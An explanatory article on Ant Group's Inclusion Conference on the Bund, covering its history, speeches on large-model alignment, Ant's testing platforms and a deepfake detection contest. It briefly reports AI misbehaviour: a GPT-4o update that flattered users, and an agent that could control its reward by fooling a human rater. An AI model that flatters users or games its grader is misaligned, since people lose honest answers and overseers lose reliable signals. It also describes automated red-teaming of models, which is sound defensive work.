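# Ant Group's Inclusion Conference on the Bund and its AI safety forums

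## What is the Inclusion Conference, and who runs it?

The Inclusion Conference on the Bund (外滩大会) is a technology and finance conference held in Shanghai in September. It is named after the Bund, the city's old riverside banking street, but takes place at the Huangpu World Expo Park further along the river. The programme includes speeches, panels, a public technology exhibition, contests, investor meetings and a job fair. Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, started the conference in 2020 as a fair for financial technology, or fintech. AI has since become its main focus, and some sessions now cover the safety of AI models, forged faces and voices, and software that spends money for its users.

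The "Bund Summit" (外滩年会) is a separate finance meeting that began in 2019, though some English texts use its name for the Inclusion Conference. Yicai's *2026外滩年会即将举行* (2026) lists Tsinghua University and the China Finance 40 Forum, a think tank, as hosts of the October 2026 meeting. *Jack Ma is the poster child of Chinese tech* (Elegant and Chandler, 2020) and *Trending in China* (Mowbray, 2020) both report that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and Ant, gave his speech against "outdated supervision" of finance at the Bund Summit on 24 October 2020. The first Inclusion Conference had closed four weeks earlier. Huangpu District Government's *黄浦区金融业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), a five-year plan for the district's finance industry, also lists the two events separately.

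### From fintech fair to AI conference

Ant announced the first conference in January 2020 and scheduled it for April, with Alipay, Ant and Alibaba as organisers, according to Fintech News Hong Kong's *Ant Financial Debuts World's Leading Fintech Conference, To Take Place In Shanghai* (2020). It opened five months late, on 24 September, and ran for three days online and in Shanghai. Ant Group (2020) listed the main themes as the digital economy, digital finance, innovative technology and sustainability. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, spoke on the economic outlook. Afternoon forums covered open banking, insurance and new ways of sending money abroad, and Mastercard and the Kenyan telephone company Safaricom had stands. Ant did not include AI safety among its highlights of the conference.

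The second conference was scheduled for 10 to 12 September 2021. Four weeks beforehand, the organising committee postponed it in INCLUSION Conference on the Bund's *关于第二届外滩大会延期举办的通知* (2021), citing stricter epidemic controls, and promised to announce a new date once it had one. No new date came until 2023. During those years Ant was also rebuilding after its share offering collapsed in November 2020, but the committee gave only the epidemic as its reason for the postponement.

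The conference returned on 7 September 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, when Chinese companies were releasing their own large models (大模型), which are large AI models trained on broad data, such as the language models behind chatbots. Wenhui Daily (2023) reported that nearly 20 Nobel laureates, Turing Award winners and members of China's two national academies attended the opening, and devoted much of its article to their views on AI. In 2024 the organisers added an AI innovation contest and a stage for young inventors (徐 and 周, 2024). The 2025 conference included a "town" filled with robots, and the 2026 theme was the AI economy.

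| Year | Dates | Theme | Forums | Speakers | Exhibition, m² | On site / online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24–26 Sept | Envision Tomorrow | over 40* | – | 13,000* | – |
| 2023 | 7–9 Sept | Technology for a sustainable future | – | – | 8,000 | – |
| 2024 | 5–7 Sept | Technology for a sustainable future | 36, plus main forum | over 500 | 10,000 | 52,000 / over 10 million |
| 2025 | 10–13 Sept | Path to Innovative Growth | 45* | 550* | 10,000, plus 5,000 market* | 61,000 / over 20 million |
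| 2026 | 9–12 Sept | Building the AI Economy Together | over 40* | over 600* | 15,000* | over 78,000* / 23 million* |

Ant Group or the organisers issued the figures marked with an asterisk. The 2020 figures come from Ant's announcement, and the theme comes from Ren (2020), in *INCLUSION Fintech Conference Opens in Shanghai Today*. The 2025 programme figures come from a committee briefing, reported in Huanqiu's *2025外滩大会下周开幕 16位院士、图灵奖得主领衔40多场思想盛宴* (2025), and from a closing press release, ACCESS Newswire's *2025 Inclusion·Conference on the Bund Successfully Concludes in Shanghai* (2025). The source for 2026 is another press release, openPR's *The 2026 Inclusion Conference on the Bund Successfully Concludes in Shanghai* (2026).

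The unmarked figures are not much more independent. The 2023 floor area comes from China Daily's *2023 Inclusion Conference on the Bund opens in Shanghai* (2023), and the size of the 2024 programme comes from 金's *既专业又接地气的科技嘉年华* (2024). The 2024 attendance comes from Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global voices gather in Shanghai as Inclusion Conference opens* (2025), which credits the news site The Paper and the publicity department of Huangpu District. The 2025 attendance comes from Xinmin Evening News' *2025外滩大会昨天闭幕* (2025). Shanghai United Media Group, which publishes Xinmin Evening News, Wenhui Daily and The Paper, is on the organising committee, so a good part of the local coverage comes from one of the conference's organisers.

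The attendance series also mixes units. Xinmin Evening News counted 61,000 attendances (人次) at the 45 forums in 2025, so a person who went to three forums may well count three times, whereas the English accounts of 2024 and 2026 refer to visitors and attendees. The event has plausibly grown, since the floor space and the number of exhibitors rose too, but an exact growth rate would not be very informative. The reported floor area is also imprecise. *2026 Inclusion Conference on the Bund held in Shanghai* (Xinhua, 2026) gives "nearly" 15,000 square metres for the 2026 exhibition, while the committee's account gives more than 15,000.

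### Who hosts it

Ant hosted the conference in 2020. The contract that ticket buyers had to accept, Ant Blockchain Technology's *Notice on the Update of the Conference User Service Agreement* (2020), lists an Ant subsidiary as "Host". Alibaba Cloud supplied the information technology, and Ant's privacy policy governed the host's handling of visitors' data. *Shanghai to Host First Inclusion Fintech Conference* (Duan, 2020) also names Ant and Alipay as hosts.

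The formal host today is the organising committee. Yangtse Evening Post's *外滩大会下周开幕* (2026) lists it as host, with Shanghai's municipal financial regulator and the Huangpu District government as public supporters. SHINE's *Shanghai hosts flagship financial technology event* (2023) has the fullest list of committee members: Shanghai United Media Group, five universities (Tsinghua, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Tongji and Zhejiang), the Shanghai Bund Investment Group and Ant Group.

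Ant is formally one of at least eight members of the committee, but it does more than an equal share of the work. The committee posted its 2021 postponement notice on an Alipay web server. In 2026, Ant's overseas arm, Ant International, moved its annual product event, Voyage, into the conference. Ant's investment network helped connect start-ups with investors that year, and its chief executive, Han Xinyi, joined a panel on AI agents as parties to a trade. The event can fairly be described as closely tied to Ant, though the name "Ant's conference" is somewhat out of date.

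The authorities' support gives the conference credibility, and they use the event to promote their own work. Shanghai's deputy mayor Xie Dong opened the 2023 conference by promising more fintech pilot schemes. Huanqiu reported that the city's science and technology commission provided guidance for the 2025 contests. Huangpu District Government wants more than 1,000 fintech companies in the district under its new five-year plan and promises to support the conference as part of the same effort to promote the Bund as a financial brand.

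### How a forum comes together

Apart from the opening session, most of the discussion takes place in what the organisers call insight forums (见解论坛). Each has its own theme and speakers, and the organisers usually run it with an outside partner, which may be a university, an industry association, a company or a public body. Outside partners have been involved since the first year, when the Huangpu government co-sponsored a forum on technology and finance. Several professors from SAIF, the finance school of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, spoke at that forum, according to the school. In 2025 the committee organised a "global theme day" with InvestHK, the Hong Kong government's investment promotion office, and GFTN, the organiser of the Singapore FinTech Festival. Both had forums again in 2026. GFTN's covered cross-border payments and rules for making AI payment systems trustworthy, and InvestHK's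 was about mainland companies expanding abroad.

Speakers come by invitation. The committee's announcements refer to invited guests and mention only one open call, in 2025, for the innovators' stage, where members of the public gave short talks and performances. When a partner runs a forum, it probably chooses most of the speakers, though the announcements don't specify who makes the final decision. This affects how far a speech can be relied on, because a company's security chief may use an insight forum to present the company's own product and test results to an audience the company helped assemble, whereas a speaker at an academic conference has normally had a paper accepted by reviewers.

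### Why a payments company cares about AI security

Ant's oldest reason for its interest in AI safety is fraud. A payment company has to check who is asking it to move money, and in China it often does this by scanning the person's face. The app compares the camera image with a photograph on record, then runs a liveness check to confirm that a real person is present, for instance by asking the user to blink or turn their head. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that someone has made or altered with AI so that it passes as real. With a good enough deepfake, a thief can try to beat both steps by holding a screen up to the camera or by feeding the file into the app in place of the camera signal. The conference's competitions on deepfake detection and AI defence are directly relevant to this kind of fraud.

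Instead of attacking the face check, thieves can also trick customers into making payments themselves. No identity check stops this, because the customer's identity is genuine. The 2025 exhibition had an anti-fraud zone where Ant's health app AQ taught older visitors to spot scams and false medical claims, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Inclusion·Conference spotlights AI, next-generation tech* (2025).

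At the 2023 conference, Ant also released a large model of its own for finance, with one assistant for consumers and another for finance professionals. 金 (2023), in *外滩大会助力上海建设具有全球竞争力的金融科技中心*, reported that Ant was testing it on its wealth and insurance platforms and planned to connect it to all the digital finance business it ran with financial institutions. Ant assessed the model on 28 kinds of financial task in five categories, including compliance. It also announced that the model had passed questions from the qualifying exams for securities and insurance staff, doctors and pharmacists. These results are Ant's own, and exam questions are a weak guide to the errors that matter in a regulated business. A model that knows the securities syllabus can still recommend an unsuitable fund to a pensioner or invent last year's return, and such errors concern the regulator as well as the customer.

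Two terms related to this problem recur in the conference's speeches. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers and users intend and value. SHINE paraphrased He Jifeng, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as telling the 2023 audience that alignment was crucial to concerns about privacy and safety. Trustworthy AI (可信AI) is the broader label in Chinese policy and industry for AI that is secure, robust, explainable, fair and accountable. This label is broad enough to cover almost anything a vendor sells as security, so it helps to ask in each case which of the five properties someone has measured.

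The newest reason is the AI agent (智能体), a system that plans and takes actions for a user, such as calling tools or making payments. CKGSB Knowledge's *Ant Group's Quiet Return* describes AI, including a family of models called Ling and an agent called Ah Bao, as a large part of Ant's recovery from its failed share offering. In July 2026 Ant opened public testing of an AI version of Alipay that can order a meal, call a taxi or send a parcel from one spoken request, according to DoNews' *2026外滩大会，我们该读懂哪些信号？* (2026), an opinion column favourable to the company. The same column reports that Ant's health agent has over 100 million users.

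When an AI agent that can pay makes an error, the user may end up with a wrong purchase rather than just a wrong answer, and an attacker who can slip instructions to the agent may get at the user's money. So Ant has to establish what a user has authorised and be able to prove it afterwards. It also has to persuade people to grant that authority in the first place. Han Xinyi admitted at the 2026 conference that commerce through agents was growing much more slowly than expected. He attributed this to merchants and users waiting for each other, rather than to fear of theft, though a few well-publicised thefts would not help. Ant's first-hand experience of the problem and its commercial interest both bear on the standards and products it has brought to the conference.

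### The rules in force by September 2023

Two sets of Chinese rules, both new when the conference resumed, gave companies further reasons to take an interest. The Cyberspace Administration of China and two ministries issued the first, the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services, in November 2022, and it took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the legal term for using deep learning and similar techniques to generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes, so it covers much more than deepfakes.

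Under these provisions, a provider must verify its users' real identities before they can publish, add a technical mark to what its tools produce, and keep logs. If the result could mislead the public, as with a swapped face or an imitated voice, the provider must also add a visible label. Nobody may remove or hide the marks. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt the user to tell the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. Labelling helps with honest and careless users, but a criminal who runs an open model on a private computer adds no label and asks for no consent, so a payment company still needs a detector.

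Seven government bodies issued the second set, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, about three weeks before the conference opened. Providers must use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for any personal information in the data. They must also take effective steps to make output more accurate and reliable. If they find illegal content, they must stop it, remove it, correct the model (for example by further training), and report the matter. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

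The measures therefore apply to a consumer assistant such as Ant's once it opens to the public, but not to a model used only inside the company's research department. Both sets of rules mainly govern what a model learns from, what it produces, and whether people can tell that a machine made the output. Neither determines who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing.

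## What did speakers say about the safety of large models?

On the opening day of the 2023 conference, He Jifeng explained why he thought large models needed alignment. The public had known these models for less than a year, and he compared the experience to living in a dark primeval jungle, where people sense danger everywhere but can't see it clearly. According to Wenhui Daily, he said that large models, unlike earlier AI, show signs of general intelligence and had spread very quickly into work and daily life. A face-recognition system does one job in one place, whereas people paste contracts, medical questions and computer code into the same chatbot.

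His main worry was privacy. Personal information can leak through training, for instance if a model memorises a phone number and later repeats it to a stranger. It can also leak during use, because a user who asks about a medical test result has to share it. Users therefore have to give up either their privacy or the service. He Jifeng added that because models generate new text, leaks are more varied and harder to prevent. A filter can catch a stored identity number, but it will struggle with a paraphrase that reveals the same person's employer, street and illness.

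He Jifeng's remedy was alignment, which he defined as serving both human values and the designers' interests and preventing unintended harm. He compared AI to Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, who wears a golden headband that tightens when the monk Tang Sanzang recites a spell to punish him for misbehaving. He Jifeng likened alignment to the spell and said it ensures that nobody can use the technology however they please.

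The comparison is a little misleading because the headband works by causing pain from outside, whereas alignment training changes the model itself. He Jifeng's definition also treats human values and the designers' interests as the same, but in a payment app they can differ, for example when the company earns more from one fund than from another.

Alignment also leaves part of the privacy problem unsolved. A well-aligned model may refuse to reveal a phone number, but the company that runs it can still read what users type. A white paper released at the same conference addressed this by describing how to run a large model on data that stays encrypted. Huanqiu reported that the technique already covered a model's whole computation, but gave no figures for its speed or cost.

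### How alignment training works

He Jifeng described two methods, both based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. One uses human feedback to steer the model towards better answers. In practice, developers usually show a person two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a separate "reward model" to predict these choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and a standard formula turns two scores into the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

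P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that the person chooses A is about 82%. Equal scores give 50%. If the person chose B, training raises B's score relative to A's. After many such comparisons, the developers use the reward model to grade new answers from the large model, and adjust the large model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They usually add a penalty for changing the model too much from the original, because otherwise the answers can get longer and worse while the scores keep rising.

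In the other method, developers write down principles in advance, and the system uses them to produce an initial ranking of the model's answers automatically. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, had published a well-known version in 2022 under the name "constitutional AI". A model might receive two answers and an instruction to choose the one that reveals less personal information. Its choices then replace human choices in training the reward model. This is cheaper than hiring people, and outsiders can read and criticise the principles. But if the judging model misapplies a principle, it will repeat the mistake across the whole training set.

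Both methods teach a model to score well with a grader, which isn't quite the same as behaving well. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and traced part of the problem to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

He Jifeng seems to have recognized some of this difficulty. He said that alignment was a test of culture as well as technology, and that people's training methods had to align with human values too. The Monkey King's story supports his point. In one episode, a demon disguises itself as a harmless girl and then as her parents. The Monkey King recognizes the demon and strikes, but the monk is fooled, so he recites the spell and sends his protector away. A person who rates a long financial answer without spotting the error in it is much like the monk.

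### Uncertainty, and whether AI should resemble people

Michael I. Jordan, an American machine-learning researcher, spoke on the same day about a different weakness. He said that ChatGPT can't answer when asked whether it is sure of what it has just written. People are good at telling each other how sure they are and at coping when they aren't, but ChatGPT had no way to quantify its uncertainty. This matters a lot in finance, where the amount a customer should invest depends on whether an adviser says "probably" or "certainly".

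Jordan overstated the point slightly. A language model does calculate probabilities as it chooses each word. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published that March, found that the model's confidence on test questions closely matched its accuracy before alignment training, but less closely afterwards. So the model contained useful information about uncertainty, and the kind of training that He Jifeng recommended had damaged some of it. People who rate answers may well prefer a confident tone, though the report didn't establish that as the cause.

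Jordan did not expect a supercomputer to replace people. He argued that AI is by nature a collective rather than an individual, and that engineers should build cooperative, decentralised systems to help people deal with everyday uncertainty. On this view, fairness, transparency and stability are properties of the whole system, not of any one participant. For example, nobody can tell from a single refused loan whether a lender is fair, and a polite model may still be part of a process that rejects applicants from one district far more often than those from another. An audit of the lender's decisions might reveal that pattern, but aligning the model would not.

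Zhu Jun, deputy head of Tsinghua University's AI institute, questioned whether AI should imitate people. He wanted a friendly assistant for dangerous places and for tasks that people do badly, and said that it need not copy or "align with" humans in body, behaviour or brain. Zhu used the same Chinese word for alignment (对齐) as He Jifeng, but he was talking about resemblance rather than values, so the two don't contradict each other. His Tsinghua colleague Liu Zhiyuan disagreed with him and wanted researchers to use human intelligence as their benchmark for general AI, including the use of tools, physical bodies and group behaviour.

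### How Ant tests and filters its models

Ant and Tsinghua launched a testing platform, 蚁鉴2.0 (Yijian 2.0), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai two months before the 2023 conference. Huanqiu's *蚂蚁集团发布AI安全检测平台“蚁鉴2.0” 可实现用生成式能力检测生成式模型* (2023) describes it as a tool that uses generative AI to test generative AI. It simulates a criminal user, automatically writing large numbers of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. It then reports weaknesses in content, data security and ethics, including leaked personal details, illegal material and bias. Li Junkui, a technology head at Ant, likened it to a hacker who looks for faults around the clock. He Jifeng gave a speech on trustworthy AI at the same forum.

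The platform also has tools for testing robustness and explainability. The explainability tool rates how well a system explains its results, using more than 20 measures under seven headings, such as completeness, accuracy and stability. Ant offered developers all three kinds of test for free and said they could connect a model without writing a test program.

Sun Bowen, the platform's technical lead, gave more detail at the 2023 Pujiang Innovation Forum, a separate event. According to AntTech's *Ensuring Trustworthy and Secure AI*, a summary of a post from Ant's technology blog, the platform had over a million test cases and sorted risks into 199 sub-categories. Ant removes harmful material from the training data, tests the model before release, and then trains it further on examples based on the failures. After release, Ant reconstructs attacks to learn how they worked. Other defences check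 user input for risky intentions, assess requests in context, and let staff update the protection quickly when new attacks appear.

These numbers measure effort more than safety. A million cases could include many near-copies of the same attack, and a model trained on examples from the testing system may learn to handle that system's style of attack rather than attacks in general. Fresh tests would help, and the platform produces tens of thousands of new samples a day, according to BestHub, a website that republishes summaries of technology posts. Ant's accounts of the platform don't give the rates a buyer would most like to know, which are how often the tests miss successful attacks and how often the filters block harmless requests.

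Ant later sold testing and filtering together as 蚁天鉴 (Yitianjian). According to one BestHub summary, the package contains the testing platform 蚁鉴 and a defence platform called 天鉴 (Tianjian), and protects Zhi Xiao Bao, the consumer finance assistant that Ant presented at the 2023 conference. 蚁鉴 looks for faults before release, and 天鉴 guards the model while people use it. The English summaries do not clearly distinguish the product names, and one also uses Tianjian to cover Ant's detectors for forged media.

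It is unclear whether Ant launched 蚁天鉴 at the 2023 conference. Huanqiu's report on the technology shown there describes a "future security laboratory" with a live AI-against-AI contest, where visitors got a verdict, the model's reasons and a scored test report. This sounds like the same family of products, but the report doesn't mention 蚁天鉴. Ant has since moved on to AI agents, software that acts for users, and in July 2026 it released an open-source safeguard for them called SingGuard-NSFA (Ant Group, 2026).

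### Reliability and the 2024 framework

By 2024 the speakers were more concerned with whether a bank or hospital could rely on large models than with what the models might become. The main discussion took place on 5 September at a forum on the limits of large models' creativity and the uses people might imagine for them. The China Association for Artificial Intelligence and Ant organised the forum, according to AntTech's *2024 Inclusion·Bund Conference Forum*, and a branch of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, hosted it.

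Sun Maosong of Tsinghua said that large models' creativity was almost unlimited in principle but limited in practice by their weak spots. Agents built on the models available then could complete only a small part of many tasks, and he asked for patience. Yan Junjie, founder of the AI company MiniMax, told the conference that AI could turn from an assistant into a real productive force once error rates fell to single digits (Wenhui Daily, 2024). Even that would be a modest standard for an agent, because if each step goes wrong 5% of the time and nobody corrects the errors, a ten-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time.

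Qiao Yu, a leading scientist at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, returned to Jordan's problem. He expected that larger models trained on more kinds of data would become more capable but would still hallucinate, or present false claims as fact, because they can't detect the limits of their knowledge. He also thought their energy use and cost were unsustainable. He suggested research into reinforcement learning, symbolic reasoning and structured knowledge as an alternative. The two paths turned out to be less separate than he implied, since a week later OpenAI released o1, a large language model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers.

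At the forum, Ant and CAICT published a research report on how to make large models trustworthy in finance, healthcare and government services, with case studies from each. AntTech's summary, also titled *Large Model Industry Trustworthy Application Framework Research Report*, lists four aims, which are professionalism, controllability, authenticity and security. It recommends that developers apply different safeguards at different stages of building and using a model. Wang Aihua, CAICT's deputy chief engineer, called the framework an initial exploration. Twelve founding members set up an industry alliance at the forum, with committees for medicine, finance and basic technology.

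*Reference Framework for Trustworthy Application of Large-scale Models in Finance* (2025), a later document from the Zhongguancun fintech alliance (ZFIDA), gives a much better idea of what the four aims mean in practice. It is a group standard, which in China is a voluntary standard issued by an industry association. Ant proposed it, and several national banks, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and some of Ant's affiliates helped draft it. It uses the same four aims, so it probably grew out of the same work.

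| Aim | Meaning in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|
| Professionalism | Terms, reasoning and procedures meet the standards of the financial industry |
| Controllability | Staff can predict, govern and audit the system, and fixed outside rules can direct its main decisions |
| Authenticity | Factual statements are accurate, and staff can trace them to a reliable source |
| Security | The system resists attacks and protects data throughout its life |

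The drafters treat the model as a powerful but unreliable component and surround it with fixed procedures instead of trying to perfect it. Suppose a customer asks an assistant to compare two funds. A filter first checks the request for attacks. The system then picks a procedure that experts wrote in advance, partly in computer code and partly in plain language. It looks up the funds' figures in a database, then uses a calculator to work out the returns and the model to write the explanation. A final filter can remove private data and add a risk warning.

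The system runs checks along the way. Some are simple rules, such as rejecting a social insurance claimant whose age is not between 0 and 150. The system can also compare answers from several models, or work backwards from an answer to see whether it leads to the original question. If a check fails, the system tries again, perhaps after pointing out the error to the model. It can then switch to a simpler method. If nothing works, it passes the case to a human expert with a full record of the steps.

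All this depends on the idea that checking an answer is often much easier than producing one, as with a completed sudoku or a quotation that anyone can compare with its source. The idea works well for a fund's return last year but much less well for whether the fund suits a particular pensioner, because checking that advice takes nearly as much judgement as giving it. Comparing models' answers also helps less than it seems to, since models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Still, this approach is a more practical response to hallucination than hoping the next model won't hallucinate, and the full record would help a customer who later complains. Most of the detailed provisions are recommendations, and they cover only how a company uses a model, not how anyone trains it.

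The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA) also released a standard at the conference for securing the supply chain behind large models. A bank that uses a model depends on other people's data, software and trained models, and an attacker could tamper with any of them. AntTech's *WDTA Releases First International Standard for Large‑Model Supply‑Chain Security* lists Ant, Microsoft, Google and Meta among the contributors. The academy is not one of the traditional international standards bodies, and companies that help draft a standard aren't committed to following it. A conference session on AI and productivity included a demonstration of live face-swapping.

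### Sutton's case against fear

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, addressed the 2025 opening session by video. He said fear of AI was exaggerated and that certain organisations and people stoked it because they benefited from it, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025) lists these fears as bias, job loss and human extinction.

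Sutton's alternative was "decentralised cooperation". In an economy, people with different goals and abilities work together without sharing one purpose, and Sutton thought AI agents could coexist peacefully in the same way. He had explained the politics behind this more fully in Singapore three months earlier, arguing that many calls for safety are really calls for central control, and that central authorities may abuse their power or stifle useful activity. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) also reports his advice to change AI's environment instead of the AI itself, so that cooperation becomes the natural choice. In *The future of AI*, a talk in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) again opposed central control based on fear.

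This is a serious objection to He Jifeng's headband analogy, because someone has to control the headband. If alignment serves the designers' interests, a company or government that controls a widely used model gains considerable power over its users, however well the model behaves. Sutton is also right that the surroundings matter. A badly designed market can reward dishonest agents even if every developer has tried to train honest ones.

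The rest of his case is weaker. Bias, job loss and extinction are different problems with different evidence, so calling all three exaggerated at once isn't much help. Researchers can measure bias in a lending model today, but nobody can run an experiment on extinction. The argument about who benefits from fear doesn't settle much either, because some people do gain from alarm and companies that sell AI gain from reassurance, but neither incentive is evidence of how large the risk is.

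Sutton's predictions are also hard to reconcile with his optimism. He told the conference that AI would surpass human intelligence and that power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents. People cooperate in an economy partly because they need each other and partly because courts and police enforce their contracts. If AI systems hold most of the power, it is hard to see why they would still need human partners or who would enforce a contract against them. He Jifeng's case for alignment is strongest here, because an agent with suitable goals would treat people well even when it no longer had to.

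Sutton's definition of intelligence raises a further difficulty. He considers an agent intelligent to the extent that it can predict and control the signals it receives, especially its reward. If the reward comes from a human rater, the agent can control it by doing good work or by fooling the rater. AlphaGo, one of Sutton's examples, avoided this problem because its reward came from winning games of Go. Financial advice has no comparable measure of success, and a satisfied customer may not discover for years that the advice was bad. Sutton's argument for learning from experience is therefore most reassuring for tasks with a clear and reliable measure of success.

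Two other speakers that day came closer to combining the two positions. Ma Yi, a computer scientist at the University of Hong Kong, argued that the large models of the time had knowledge but lacked real intelligence, because they couldn't check and correct themselves. He called for systems built on mathematical principles that people can inspect. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wanted worldwide cooperation, as Sutton did, but with verifiable commitments and ways for society to find and correct its mistakes, according to Huanqiu's *从前沿想象到AI落地,创新如何重塑增长* (2025). Harari worried most that companies would ignore safety limits to gain a commercial advantage, a motive missing from Sutton's account of who benefits from fear.

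## What did the deepfake and AI-defence competitions test, and what did they show?

The conference's first contest on AI security, the Global Multimedia Deepfake Detection Challenge, opened on 1 July 2024 and announced its winners two days before that year's conference. The conference and Ant Group co-hosted it, with a prize pool of 1 million yuan (about $137,000), according to Ant Digital Technologies' *The Global Multimedia Deepfake Detection Challenge 2024 Officially Announced* (2024). Entrants had to build a model that estimates the probability that a face is fake. One track used still images, and the other used video clips with sound, in which the picture, the voice or both could be fake.

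### The data and the rules

The organisers built a dataset called MultiFF for the contest. Their own paper, *Inclusion 2024 · Global Multimedia Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), describes how they made the fake images with 81 methods. Some swap one person's face for another's, some animate a photograph, and others change a person's age or hair or generate a new face. FaceForensics++, an older and widely used dataset, has four methods. MultiFF has over 600,000 clips and, by the organisers' description, over 900,000 images, though their itemised counts add up to nearly 1.2 million.

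The organisers kept some kinds of fake out of the training data and used them only in the tests. This matters because a detector can learn the telltale flaws of one face-swapping program and then miss fakes made by another.

Teams had about two months to train their models, using only the data provided and standard pre-trained networks. They then had eight days to submit predictions for a public test set, with feedback twice a day. The best 20 teams in each track handed over their code, and the organisers ran it on a hidden test set, so teams couldn't tune their models to that test. The hidden test counted for 60% of the final mark, and the public test and a technical report for 20% each.

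The tests used a measure called AUC, the "area under the curve". A detector gives each face a suspicion score, and whoever runs it chooses a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Two rates follow from that choice:

catch rate = fakes flagged / all fakes

false-alarm rate = real faces flagged / all real faces

A low threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real faces. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real face, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

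Published participation figures vary widely. Zhang and colleagues count about 1,500 teams and 5,000 valid submissions, while PR Newswire's *2024 Global Multimedia Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2024) gives over 2,200 participants from 26 countries. These figures are consistent if most teams had one or two members. A third figure, over 7,000 teams, covers the deepfake contest and a separate one on financial AI, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Intl teams crowned in 2024 Inclusion's first AI innovation competition* (2024) and AntTech's *2024 Inclusion Bund Conference AI Innovation Competition and Deepfake Challenge Results* (2024). A University of Macau notice, Macao SAR Government's *UM students win championship at global deepfake detection competition*, attributes all 7,000 to the deepfake contest, probably by mistake.

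### How the leading teams worked

JTGroup, a team from the University of Macau and City University of Hong Kong, won the image track and 100,000 yuan. The team noticed that ordinary image-recognition networks scored lower on the public test than on the validation data. EfficientNet-B4, for example, fell from an AUC of 0.994 to 0.930. The team therefore sorted the images into 20 clusters that roughly matched the type of forgery, and used them to divide the data so that each model encountered unfamiliar fakes during development. Averaging the results of seven models trained this way raised the public test score to 0.981.

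Aegis, in second place, made extra fakes with other face-swapping tools and gave its models several versions of each picture, including one that brings out fine noise. Generating or pasting in a face can disturb the noise that a camera leaves in a photograph, even when the face looks perfect. VisionRush, from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, came third with two networks that also processed both the picture and its noise. In the team's own additional test, the system caught 99% of 16,680 fakes from 21 tools and datasets but wrongly flagged about 5% of 15,000 real images.

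The press release gives JTGroup's "accuracy rate" as 97.038%, and the city's notice calls the same number a detection rate. Neither explains the calculation. The organisers ranked detectors by AUC, so the number is probably a version of that score. If so, it doesn't mean that the system caught 97 of every 100 fakes.

Tang Yongwei, a self-taught enthusiast who entered alone, won the audio-video track with a system that checked for mismatches between lip movements and sound. ShuKing, the runner-up, used one general video model for the picture and another for an image of the sound. It cut long clips into four-second pieces and kept the highest suspicion score, since a single forged passage makes a clip fake. The Illusion Hunters came third using only the audio. They reduced each soundtrack to 13 averaged measurements and fed these to a simple classifier. This method is fast and needs little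 computing power, but it cannot detect a swapped face over a genuine voice.

China Unicom, a state-owned telephone company, finished 18th in the image track. Zhu, Nan and Lian (2024), in *Data-Driven Deepfake Image Detection Method*, report a best score of 0.969, not far behind the winner's. They trained their network on extra "fakes" made by erasing facial features, enlarging part of a picture or turning it into a cartoon, and they credit this variety with making the detector much better at handling unknown attacks. Their results don't really support that, because the best version used only two kinds of alteration, and adding four more lowered the score slightly, to 0.966. They also give no score for the same network without any alterations.

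### False alarms and unfamiliar fakes

The most useful results are in the organisers' follow-up analysis, which measured how the leading teams did on kinds of fake missing from the training data. These are the figures for the audio-video track.

| Team | Fakes caught at 10% false alarms | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Yongwei (1st) | 53.4% | 37.5% | 15.5% |
| ShuKing (2nd) | 41.3% | 34.3% | 22.8% |
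| The Illusion Hunters (3rd) | 16.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

A system that flagged 10% of clips at random would catch 10% of the fakes, so the third-placed entry was only a little better than chance. The order of the top two also depends on the threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, ShuKing caught about 1.5 times as many fakes as the winner.

A high AUC can hide this weakness because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no bank would use. False-alarm rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the curve, so a detector could miss every fake in that range and still score 0.99. Zhang and colleagues write that a service with many users needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000, and that the catch rate at such levels isn't yet good enough for use.

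The rarity of fakes makes things worse. Suppose a bank runs 100,000 face checks and 1 in 1,000 of the faces is fake. A detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real faces will catch 95 of the 100 fakes. It will also flag 999 of the 99,900 genuine customers. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general, if p is the share of faces that are fake, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

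share of alarms that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 raises the share to about 49%, and cutting it to 1 in 10,000 raises it to about 90%. In the contest's test sets, by contrast, fakes made up more than half of the hidden images.

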